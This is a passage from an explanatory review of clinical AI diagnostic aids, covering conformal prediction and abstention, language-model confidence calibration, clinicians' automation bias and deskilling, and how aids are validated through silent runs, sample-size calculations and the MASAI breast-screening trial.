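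A clinic with few cases can choose a stricter cut-off, and *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) proposes such an adjustment. For example, if a clinic uses the largest of 29 scores as its cut-off, the chance that coverage is below 90% is 0.9²⁹, or about 5%. Average coverage is then 97%, so the lists are longer and more patients go to a doctor.

The accuracy of the answers a hospital acts on can also be lower than the coverage, though the two are easy to confuse. Suppose a model can output "ill", "not ill" or both, and it outputs both for 400 of 1,000 patients. Those 400 outputs cannot be wrong, because they include every possibility. With 90% coverage, 100 of the 1,000 outputs are wrong. All 100 are among the 600 definite answers, so about 17% of the definite answers are wrong.

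Average coverage also does not guarantee coverage for every group. Angelopoulos and Bates describe a population in which 90% of people always get a set containing the correct answer and the other 10%, a separate group, never do, so overall coverage is exactly 90%. People with a rare disease can be the group that is not covered. Setting a separate cut-off for each group or diagnosis fixes this, but each cut-off needs its own held-out cases. If 2% of patients have the disease, 1,000 held-out patients would include only 20 who have it, almost as few as in the first row of the table.

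The guarantee fails under dataset shift, when new patients come from a different population than the calibration cases. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested five models for chronic kidney disease with a 90% coverage target. Coverage was 80% to 98% on test patients from the original dataset, but 21% to 25% on patients from another hospital. Choosing at random between the two possible diagnoses would have done better. This was a deliberate stress test and most shifts will be milder, but a clinic that uses another hospital's cut-off still has no guarantee.

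### Confidence in language models

A language model can write its confidence next to its answer, which requires nothing extra and lets the clinician see the number. *Answer or Defer?* (Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether withholding answers below a confidence cut-off would work for brain scans. Eight models with public weights looked at single MRI slices and answered whether each showed a tumour or other gross abnormality. On slices from patients treated for glioma, a type of brain tumour, no cut-off kept errors to 5% for any model. When 10% errors were allowed, one model could answer for 24.4% of slices and the others for at most 2.5%. The researchers chose these cut-offs using the correct answers, so a hospital would probably get worse results.

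Gemma-4-12B, the best of the eight models, had an average confidence of 97% when it reported an abnormality and about 90% when it reported none, whether it was right or wrong. Its confidence therefore depended on which answer it gave, and gave almost no indication of whether that answer was correct. Rescaling the confidence scores would not help, because the cases would stay in the same order. A test on healthy volunteers would also have been misleading, because the two models that met an error target there without handing over any slices were among those that missed the most abnormalities in patients.

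*Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) found a similar result for skin photographs. Three commercial models had average confidence scores between 4.1 and 4.2 out of 5, and their scores had a correlation of at most 0.18 with dermatologists' confidence on the same cases. A confidence cut-off would therefore have missed most of the cases that the dermatologists found difficult.

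Results on written questions are more mixed. *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 500 medical exam questions. GPT-5 answered 83% correctly with an average confidence of 81%, so it was well calibrated overall. GPT-4o answered 78% correctly with an average confidence of 91%, and Mistral-7B, a small open model, answered 50% correctly with an average confidence of 99%. The researchers then replaced the correct option with "insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-5 chose this option for only 19.2% of the questions and GPT-4o for 38.2%.

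This makes GPT-5 look worse than GPT-4o, but its confidence fell too, to an average of 69%. It gave a wrong answer with high confidence (about 80% or more) on 18.6% of the questions, compared with 42.8% for GPT-4o. If both models had withheld answers below that level of confidence, GPT-5 would have been safer. The test is also somewhat unfair to all five models, because the questions still contained the information needed to answer them and only the right option was missing. Newer models may behave differently.

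Another approach is to ask the same question several times and treat agreement as confidence. Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, did this with 34 models and 200 radiology questions. Agreement, where 100% means that every answer was the same, averaged 94.9% for correct answers and was only slightly lower, at 87.8%, for wrong answers that could seriously harm a patient.

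A model can give the same answer every time it is asked and still be wrong. *Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) studied a system built on a small language model that samples eight answers to each question. On one set of exam questions, all eight answers agreed 746 times, and 100 of those shared answers (13.4%) were wrong. To find the wrong ones, Wang and colleagues compared the reasons given for the eight answers, then retrieved evidence against the shared answer and asked again. Wrong answers changed more often than correct ones. They set a cut-off using a statistical test designed to keep the error rate among accepted answers below 15%. Controlling that error rate is closer to what a hospital needs than controlling coverage. The system then answered 55.3% of the unanimous questions, and 9.0% of those answers were wrong.

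If those rates held for all 746 questions, the system would answer about 413, with 37 errors, and hand over the other 333 to a clinician. About 63 of the withheld answers would be wrong and 270 would be correct, so the clinician would review more than four correct answers for each error caught.

Training can make a model's stated confidence more accurate. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) reports a method that rewards a medical image-and-text model for confidence that matches its accuracy. On one collection of questions, the trained model made a recommendation in about 74 of every 100 cases and abstained in the rest; 71 of those recommendations were correct. Prompting seems to be less effective. In *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026), which tested models on incomplete psychiatric cases, the models with the best diagnostic accuracy still committed to a diagnosis too early, and prompts to be careful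 made them abstain too often instead. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) adds the option of asking for more information, which makes sense when a missing blood result is the only source of doubt.

### The work that abstention creates

The Dutch method saved work because two radiologists had previously read every mammogram. When an aid adds a new review, every case it passes on is extra work. In one part of *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, software sent 1,345 examinations (12.4%) for an additional human review. The reviewers called back 55 women, 11 of whom had cancer. In a simulation with a stricter setting, the software sent 896 examinations and found 10 of the 11 cancers, so the other 449 reviews had produced one more diagnosis. The extra work was tolerable because most reviews took no longer than a routine reading of about a minute.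 It would be harder to justify if each review required a specialist's appointment.

The number of abstentions can also rise without warning. Suppose an aid assesses 200 patients a day and refers 20% of them, or 40, to doctors who can review 50. If a new scanner raises the share to 30%, the doctors receive 60 cases a day and the backlog grows by 10 a day. The staff may then lower the confidence cut-off, which would let through doubtful answers just when the model has become less reliable.

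Abstentions may also affect some patients more than others. In the Dutch study, the software was more often uncertain about younger women with dense breasts, who still received the usual double reading. In a clinic without a second reader, such patients would wait longer. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites research in which abstention was harmful for under-represented conditions, because the model's confidence was less reliable for them even though its average calibration looked good.

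Finally, the person who receives the case has to get it right. In an experiment with 259 clinicians, *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that withholding potentially harmful predictions reduced the overall damage from wrong advice but increased missed diagnoses.

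## What clinicians do with a wrong suggestion

If an aid gives an answer instead of abstaining, the clinician who reads it is usually the last safeguard before the patient. But in experiments, clinicians often follow wrong advice and ignore much of the correct advice.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite available evidence against it. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses. It can lead a radiologist to order a biopsy of a harmless spot because software marked it, or to pass over a cancer because the software marked nothing. The second error is harder to guard against because nothing draws the radiologist's attention to an unmarked spot.

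### Acting on wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. The radiologists believed an AI system was suggesting grades, but the researchers had simulated the system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

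| Radiologists | Graded correctly when the suggestion was correct | Graded correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high, which in practice would mean more needless tests.

The table does not show how much worse the radiologists did than they would have alone, because they saw a suggestion for every mammogram. The figures of about 80% therefore include help from correct suggestions. A wrong grade also does not always change a patient's care, since grades 1 and 2 both lead to routine screening.

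In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers examined the same 20 brain scans with and without AI. Some scans had no aneurysm (a bulge in an artery), but the software marked one anyway. Inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of these scans as unremarkable when they worked alone and 23.3% when they saw the false mark. Very experienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable both times. Each experience level had only three readers, so individual differences could explain part of the contrast.

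*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) describes a much larger experiment. In it, 457 hospital clinicians received written cases of acute respiratory failure, with chest X-rays and laboratory results, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were as causes. Their accuracy was 73.0% without AI. It rose by 2.9 percentage points with predictions from a standard model and fell by 11.3 points with predictions from a systematically biased one. If both effects held in practice, a hospital would lose accuracy overall once more than about 20% of its patients received biased predictions and the rest received standard ones, since 0.2 × 11.3 is about the same as 0.8 × 2.9.

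Wrong advice from a language model has a similar effect, even on doctors who have learned about its weaknesses. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians were offered unaltered recommendations, and the other half were offered recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Diagnostic reasoning scores averaged 84.9% in the first group and 73.3% in the second, a difference of 14.0 points after adjustment. If the errors affected only the three altered cases, they lowered scores on those cases by about 28 points. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM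 Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so some physicians in the second group probably never saw the errors.

Clinicians may follow wrong suggestions partly out of a general habit of taking advice. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether it was labelled as coming from an AI system or from a human expert.

A doctor who agrees with a wrong suggestion may have reached the same diagnosis without it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) measured how often this happens in 260 spoken consultations between 13 family doctors and simulated patients. An AI assistant listened to all of them, but the doctors saw its suggestions in only some. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave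 a matching diagnosis in 55.8% of consultations, compared with 38.8% for doctors who could not. Seeing the suggestion therefore accounts for at most 17 points of the 55.8%, and that difference was not statistically significant. The assistant also raised the share of consultations in which the doctor's top three diagnoses included the right one, from 62.3% to 74.6%. However, the doctors had no other reference material, and the researchers' affiliations include the assistant's maker.

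In most of these experiments the researchers chose the errors and made them common. The suggestions were wrong for 30% of the mammograms in the main test and for half of the cases given to the second group of physicians in Pakistan. Participants who meet frequent errors can learn to be wary, whereas a doctor who has seen 200 correct suggestions in a row has little reason to check the next one. The experiments could therefore understate how often doctors accept wrong suggestions in practice. They could also overstate it, because a doctor with a real patient can repeat the examination or order another test, and has more reason to take care.

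Evidence from real care is sparse and mixed. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a quarter of a computer's wrong readings of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, and 10% of cases led to unnecessary drugs. In the Kenyan clinics, more than half of the harmful recommendations ended up in the documentation. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a more reassuring randomised trial, in which a classifier could not distinguish the notes of physicians who had a chatbot's assessment of the patient from those of physicians who did not. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but the comparison pooled all consultations and could have missed occasional copied errors.

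### Missing a disease because no alert came

Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study of ten British breast-screening readers, who examined 60 cases with and without AI marks. On cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The test set contained unusually many AI errors, and ten readers are too few to estimate the effect precisely.

Even an effect of that size might be worth accepting. Of 1,000 cancers, an aid with a sensitivity of 90% misses 100. Readers working alone would find about 71 of those, while readers using the aid would find about 39, or 32 fewer, because the aid had not marked them. The aid's marks on the other 900 cancers would offset this loss if they raised readers' sensitivity for those cancers by about 3.6 percentage points. In the MASAI trial, AI-supported screening had a sensitivity of 80.5%, compared with 73.8% for standard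 double reading, so the net effect was favourable. However, the women whose cancers are missed because of the aid are different from those whose cancers it helps to find.

### Explanations as a safeguard

Many developers add an explanation, such as a heat map, so that clinicians can see when a model has used the wrong evidence. Jabbour and colleagues tested this by showing explanations to about half of their 457 clinicians. Biased predictions lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them. The difference of 2.3 points (after rounding) was not statistically significant, with a 95% interval from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. Explanations might help a little, but they did not remove the harm.

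The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that some of the explanations in this experiment showed that the model used irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Bone density has little to do with the cause of respiratory failure, so the explanations should have been easy to use, yet the clinicians' accuracy did not recover.

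Explanations also add little when the advice is correct. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons who read brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with AI predictions and 88.5% with predictions and heat maps. The last increase was not significant.

The way developers produce explanations may be part of the problem. Sánchez notes that most methods approximate the model's reasoning after it has made a prediction. Small changes to an image can alter the explanation, and different methods can give contradictory explanations for the same output. A persuasive explanation could therefore increase a clinician's trust in an answer whether it is right or wrong.

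### Ignoring correct advice

In some settings, clinicians rely too little on aids. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) asked 223 dermatologists to judge whether 24 skin lesions were benign or malignant (*Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*). The dermatologists rated each lesion from 0 to 100, then saw a simulated AI's suggestion and could change their rating. They knew the AI was about 80% accurate, and it was wrong on 5 of the 24 lesions.

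| Dermatologist's first rating | AI suggestion | Number of such ratings | Right after seeing the suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 1,384 | 139 (10.0%) |
| Right | Wrong | 569 | 487 (85.6%) |

Overall accuracy rose by only one percentage point, to 65%, whereas following the AI every time would have given 79%. Wrong suggestions turned 14.4% of the dermatologists' right answers into wrong ones, while right suggestions corrected only 10.0% of their wrong answers. The scoring exaggerates this difference because any rating from 41 to 60 counted as wrong. A slight move towards a wrong suggestion could therefore make a right answer wrong, but correcting a wrong answer often meant crossing most of that middle range.

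Endoscopists behaved similarly in *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of Barrett's oesophagus (a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer). In 16% of cases they disregarded a correct suggestion and ended with a wrong diagnosis. Correct suggestions turned a wrong diagnosis into a right one in only 8.3% of cases, and experts benefited less than non-experts.

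Clinicians may be more likely to dismiss advice that takes more work to check. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave half of 50 physicians access to GPT-4 for difficult written cases. According to Sánchez, the median scores were 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have written poor prompts, or they may have rejected correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions, but the trial tested neither explanation. Sánchez suggests, also without a test, that the kind of task matters. A doctor can check a marked spot on an image by looking at it, but checking a proposed diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one.

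Staff also ignore correct advice because of alert fatigue. After many false alarms, they start to dismiss alerts without considering them. Staff using the original Epic Sepsis Model had good reason to do so, since about 88% of its alerts were false in the Michigan validation. At that rate, a nurse who responds to ten alerts has a 28% chance (0.88¹⁰) of finding no patient with sepsis. The nurse would correctly conclude that most alerts are false, but might then dismiss one for a patient who has sepsis.

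The reader experiments above can't measure alert fatigue, because their participants had agreed to look at every suggestion. On a ward, alerts compete with other work for staff's attention. Alerts can also be a nuisance to staff who do look at them. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) report in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* that some endoscopists found their software's sound signal disturbing and that false marks could be exhausting. One aid can cause both alert fatigue and automation bias if staff dismiss its alerts but take the absence of an alert as reassurance.

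### Loss of skill

Clinicians who get used to an aid may become worse at working without it. This would matter when the software fails, when a doctor moves to a clinic that does not have it, and when a doctor has to catch its errors.

The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, where software marks possible polyps on the video as the doctor examines the bowel. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. As Sánchez reports, they compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced the software and in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of the 795 procedures before and 22.4% of the 648 after. The 95% interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

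The procedures were not assigned at random, so the patients examined without AI in the later period may have differed from the earlier ones. Adjusting for recorded differences did not remove the association, but seasonal changes or other trends could still explain some of the fall. *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy*, a 2026 commentary, also urges caution about the result.

Pedersen and colleagues followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

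| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The only significant change was that inexperienced endoscopists improved while they had the software. Neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than before.

This result does not refute the Polish one. The Polish doctors were still using AI in their other colonoscopies, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear after the software is removed. The studies also counted different things, and the Norwegian count would not have shown whether doctors had become worse at finding very small adenomas. The Norwegian estimate was also imprecise. For experienced endoscopists, the 95% interval is compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly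 as large as the fall in Poland. Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline, although gains in experience over that time could have hidden a loss.

How the software might reduce skill is uncertain. One study found that endoscopists' eyes travelled a shorter distance when they used it, perhaps because they had begun to wait for the marks instead of searching the whole image. Nobody has shown that this habit persists or explains the Polish result.

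People can also learn an aid's errors. In earlier work by Vicente and Matute (2026, *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*), volunteers classified images of fictional tissue with help from an AI that made systematic mistakes. They kept making the same mistakes after the help stopped, although most people could do the task well alone.

### What might help

Requiring clinicians to record their own judgement before they see the output is an obvious way to prevent them from simply adopting it. Küper and colleagues used this procedure, and their dermatologists kept most of their right answers when the AI was wrong. But all the dermatologists judged first, so the study had no comparison group, and they had been told the AI's accuracy, which could also explain the result. They also kept most of their wrong answers, so committing to a judgement may make doctors resist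 good advice as well as bad.

Vicente and Matute tested warnings about error in three randomised experiments. In the first, 175 students classified tissue samples with help from a biased AI. Some read that it was wrong 20% of the time, others that it was right 80% of the time, and others nothing about its accuracy. Students who read the error rate were less likely to follow wrong suggestions than those who read the equivalent accuracy rate. In the second experiment, a general warning that AI can be wrong or biased also helped. In the third, people with AI help still made more errors than people who worked alone, so the warning reduced the harm but did not eliminate it. Practising clinicians using a useful aid may respond differently from students diagnosing a fictional disease.

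A warning about each case might be more useful than an overall error rate. In RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy*, Dratsch suggests showing users the probability of each output and making them feel accountable for their decisions, but the mammography experiment tested neither. Showing probabilities would help only if they were well calibrated, and those from language models often aren't.

Clinicians sometimes accept a suggestion even when they trust it less. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) showed 59 nurses and 9 physicians 21 written cases each. The AI recommendation was deliberately wrong in 11 of the cases. Participants trusted the wrong recommendations less, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale, but still accepted half of them. They also rejected 16.5% of the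 correct ones. After each case, they learned whether the recommendation had been right, which clinicians seldom find out so quickly in practice.

The experiment with 259 clinicians mentioned earlier gives more direct support for withholding doubtful suggestions. Missed diagnoses may have increased there because some clinicians took the lack of a suggestion to mean that nothing was wrong. A hospital that withholds suggestions should therefore display "not assessed" instead of leaving the space blank, though this too needs testing.

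The evidence for training is weaker than its popularity suggests. Errors still misled graduates of the 20-hour course in Pakistan, but Sánchez points out that the trial had no untrained group, so the course may have reduced the effect. Clinical experience seems to give some protection. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026), trainees were never right when an autism tool was wrong, while fully trained clinicians were right 66.7% of the time. Only ten decisions in that study involved a wrong suggestion, so the exact percentages mean little. Limiting an aid to experienced staff would generally be a poor solution, because inexperienced staff may gain the most from it, as the Norwegian endoscopists did.

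More time to check might help, but none of these experiments isolates its effect. Choudhury and colleagues gave one group 45 seconds per case and the other no limit, but the two groups also saw different cases. Ample time is not enough, since the physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes for six cases and were still misled. Using an aid also takes time. In the study by Cusacovich and colleagues, consultations were 10.7% longer on average with the assistant, which would add about half an hour to the day of a doctor who sees 30 patients for ten minutes each.

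## Testing an aid before patients depend on it

Clinicians catch only some of an aid's errors, so a hospital needs to know how often the aid is wrong before anyone relies on it. The hospital can test the aid most cheaply by running it on old records. It can also run the aid on current patients or, in the most demanding tests, compare what happens to patients with and without it.

### Tests on stored records

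*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "apparent performance" for a model's results on the same patients whose data were used to train it. An overfitted model does very well on this test, so a good result is almost no evidence that the model will work on new patients.

In internal validation, developers hold back part of their data, or refit the model on many resamples, to estimate how much worse it does on patients it was not trained on. The estimate is reasonable, but the test patients come from the same hospitals as the training patients, so a model that uses a shortcut or reproduces faulty labels will still pass.

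External validation tests a model on patients whose data were not used to build it. Next year's patients from the same hospital can qualify, but they can reveal only changes over time, and the model may still depend on that hospital's equipment. Testing at an unconnected hospital is more demanding. Epic's sepsis model, for example, had an AUC at Michigan well below the company's figures.

Even a good external result usually comes from records that researchers have cleaned. It can't show whether the software will receive the right data on a working ward, or how clinicians will use the output. Many studies do even less testing. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction* reviewed 75 studies of sepsis models for intensive care. Of these, 64 had an available AUC, but only 38 reported calibration and three tested the model prospectively.

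### How many patients a test needs

If an aid finds 18 of 20 cancers, its measured sensitivity is 90%, but the 95% interval runs from about 70% to 97%. The aid might miss as few as about 3% of cancers or as many as about 30%.

| Cancers found | Measured sensitivity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 90% | 70% to 97% |
| 90 of 100 | 90% | 83% to 94% |
| 900 of 1,000 | 90% | 88% to 92% |

Healthy patients add nothing to this estimate, so a study's size depends first on how many ill patients it includes:

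ill patients needed = 1.96² × S × (1 − S) ÷ d²

S is the expected sensitivity and d is the acceptable error in either direction. For an expected sensitivity of 90% and an acceptable error of 5 percentage points, the formula gives 139 ill patients, the figure Walston and colleagues gave for tuberculosis software. Halving the acceptable error quadruples the number. To get the total sample size, researchers divide the number of ill patients by the prevalence. Finding 139 ill patients therefore takes about 700 patients in a specialist clinic where 20% are ill, and 13,900 in a screening programme where 1% are.

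A hospital may care more about whether sensitivity is above some minimum than about the width of the interval. Suppose the minimum is 80% and the aid's true sensitivity is 90%. With 62 ill patients, the interval lies entirely above 80% only if the aid detects at least 56 of them, which is only slightly more likely than not. To have a 90% chance of such a result, the hospital needs about 137 ill patients.

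Researchers can save time by taking known cases from an archive and adding a few hundred healthy patients. Such a study can estimate sensitivity and specificity if the archived cases are as hard to recognise as the ones the clinic will see. Its positive predictive value applies to the clinic only after researchers recalculate it for the clinic's own prevalence.

Published validation studies are often small. *Risk of bias in machine learning and statistical models* (Lawrence, Bacila and colleagues, 2025) examined 61 validations of models that predict the height or weight of fetuses and children. The researchers who ran the validations had considered sample size in 13% of them. The median number of participants was 374, and the median number of events for yes-or-no outcomes was 85. If a diagnostic aid found 90% of 85 ill patients, the confidence interval for its detection rate would be about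 82% to 95%, which may be good enough for some purposes. Checking calibration needs more data. Dividing 374 patients into ten groups by predicted risk leaves about 37 in each. In a group whose true risk is 20%, three to 12 patients (8% to 32%) could easily have the outcome, so even a badly miscalibrated model might pass.

### Silent runs

In a silent run, the aid scores patients as they arrive, but clinicians do not see its output. Patients get their usual care, and researchers later compare the output with what happened.

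In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) describe a silent trial that prevented a bad launch. Their model used ultrasound images to predict which children with a swollen kidney had an obstruction that would need surgery. They trained it on 1,643 kidney examinations from 294 children and ran it silently at a children's hospital in Toronto from August to December 2020.

| Test of the model | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
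|---|---|---|---|
| Held-back part of the original data | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| First silent run | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| Same run, after correcting the image format | 0.84 | 99% | 26% |
| Second silent run, after retraining | 0.92 | 99% | 52% |

In the first run, the model flagged every kidney. The new patients were younger than the earlier ones, and more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right side, so the researchers first gave the model each child's age and the side of the kidney. The AUC rose only to 0.51. The main cause was that the training images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. Converting the new images to JPEG restored most of the performance. A test on archived images could easily have missed this problem, because researchers tend to prepare all their files the same way.

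Kwong and colleagues had chosen a threshold to give 90% sensitivity, but in the second run it gave 99%, and the model raised false alarms for about half of the unobstructed kidneys. A higher threshold might suit the hospital better. *Artificial intelligence in context* lists choosing thresholds among the uses of a silent run, along with checking the software's fairness and how it fits into daily work.

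The fairness check in Toronto gave reassuring but weak evidence. A version of the model that also used the child's age and the side of the kidney had a sensitivity of 100% in girls, but this was based on only six examinations of obstructed kidneys, and the 95% interval extends down to about 61%. Several of the six may also have been repeat scans of the same child, which would make the uncertainty larger.

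A silent run cannot show how an aid affects care. *High Time for Pathology AI* notes that a silent run can reveal technical failures and incompatible data but cannot directly establish that the aid reduces workload or reporting time. Researchers also need a reference standard, and many don't use one properly. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 studies of silent runs from 2015 to 2025. Nearly all reported technical measures such as the AUC, but far fewer checked the outputs against a diagnosis made in the clinic. No formal guidelines for silent runs exist, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026).

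### Reader studies and small live studies

In a reader study, clinicians judge the same cases with and without the aid. Such studies produced most of the evidence on automation bias, because researchers can choose when the aid is wrong and see who follows it. These studies measure the accuracy of the clinician and the aid together, which can be lower than that of either alone.

The main weakness of reader studies is that their mix of cases differs from ordinary practice. Fewer than one in 100 women screened for breast cancer have it, so a realistic set with 50 cancers would need more than 5,000 mammograms. Researchers therefore include a higher share of cancers, and the readers come to expect them. The number of readings can also make a study look bigger than it is. In the aneurysm experiment, nine readers produced 180 readings with AI, but from only 20 patients. Adding readers would have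 shown more about how other doctors behave, but not how the aid performs on other patients.

In a small live study, a few clinicians use the aid with real patients under close supervision. The study can reveal that alerts arrive too late, that staff ignore them or that the software crashes, but it is too small to establish safety. Even if the aid seriously harms none of 100 patients, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as 3%, because at that rate a group of 100 would escape such harm about 5% of the time. Without a comparison group, researchers also cannot tell whether better results come from the aid or from the extra attention.

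### The MASAI trial

Randomised trials solve the comparison problem, because chance decides who gets the aid. They can also show that a technically successful aid makes no difference to patients, as LungIMPACT did, but they are scarce. HealthDay's *Huge Gap Exists Between Regulatory Authorization, Clinical Validation of AI Medical Devices* (2026) reports that of 1,357 AI devices authorised in the US, only three have been evaluated for clinical effectiveness.

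In MASAI, one of the largest trials of a diagnostic aid, Swedish researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women in the national breast-screening programme to AI-supported reading or to standard reading by two radiologists between April 2021 and December 2022. They later excluded 19 of the women. In the AI-supported group, the software gave each examination a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*.

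The researchers checked safety before the trial was complete. Sánchez reports that among the first 80,033 women, screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without. The difference could have been due to chance, but it was good evidence that detection had not fallen. In the full trial the difference was clearer, and radiologists had 44% fewer readings to do.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
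|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (95% interval) | 80.5% (76.4% to 84.2%) | 73.8% (68.9% to 78.3%) |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial mainly tested whether removing the second radiologist from most mammograms would lead to more missed cancers. No trial can prove that two methods are exactly equal, because some uncertainty always remains. The researchers therefore used a non-inferiority design. They decided in advance to tolerate an increase in interval cancers of at most 20%, which is called the margin. AI-supported reading would pass if the whole 95% interval for the ratio of its interval-cancer rate to that of standard reading was below 1.20. Gommers and colleagues found a ratio of 0.88, with an interval from 0.65 to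 1.18, so it passed narrowly.

The trial found 12% fewer interval cancers with AI-supported screening, but the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. Because that range includes an increase, the trial doesn't establish a reduction. Using the figures in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, the range is 70 fewer to 28 more interval cancers per 100,000 women. If the two screening methods were equally good, chance would produce a difference at least this large 41% of the time. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* nevertheless announced "fewer missed cancer cases". In *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel more accurately calls the 12% fall nonsignificant. If the true reduction is 12%, a trial would need more than a million women for an 80% chance of establishing it.

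The interval cancers in the AI group also looked less dangerous, with 43 of the more aggressive subtypes compared with 59 in the other group, and 38 large tumours compared with 48. Gommers and colleagues present these counts as descriptive only. Even the larger gap, the 16 in aggressive subtypes, would arise by chance about one time in nine.

The rise in sensitivity is statistically firmer, but it is less informative than it seems. Sensitivity here is the share of all cancers, those found at screening plus interval cancers, that screening found. The rates imply that screening found about 75 more cancers in the AI group, while interval cancers fell by only 11. Some of the remaining extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening round, and finding them early may have helped those women. Others may have been overdiagnosed, meaning that they would never have caused trouble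 and were treated needlessly. Finding either kind raises sensitivity. The European panel thinks the extra cancers point to a real benefit because most were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. This is plausible, but some small cancers grow so slowly that they would never have caused symptoms. Sánchez notes that none of the trial's analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

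The result may not carry over to other programmes. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), notes that the trial took place in one country, with one AI system, one type of mammography machine and fairly experienced radiologists. The trial also recorded no data on race or ethnicity. Results may also differ between software versions. MASAI used version 1.7, and the comparison of versions found that version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for version 1.7. Both versions gave it to only about 45% of interval cancers, so under the MASAI rule a single radiologist would have read the other 55%.

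### What the checklists demand

Readers can judge a study only if the researchers report what they did, so several groups have published reporting checklists. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) covers studies of prediction models, and *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025) covers studies of diagnostic accuracy. PROBAST+AI is instead for people who judge a finished study.

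| Checklist | Used for | What it demands |
|---|---|---|
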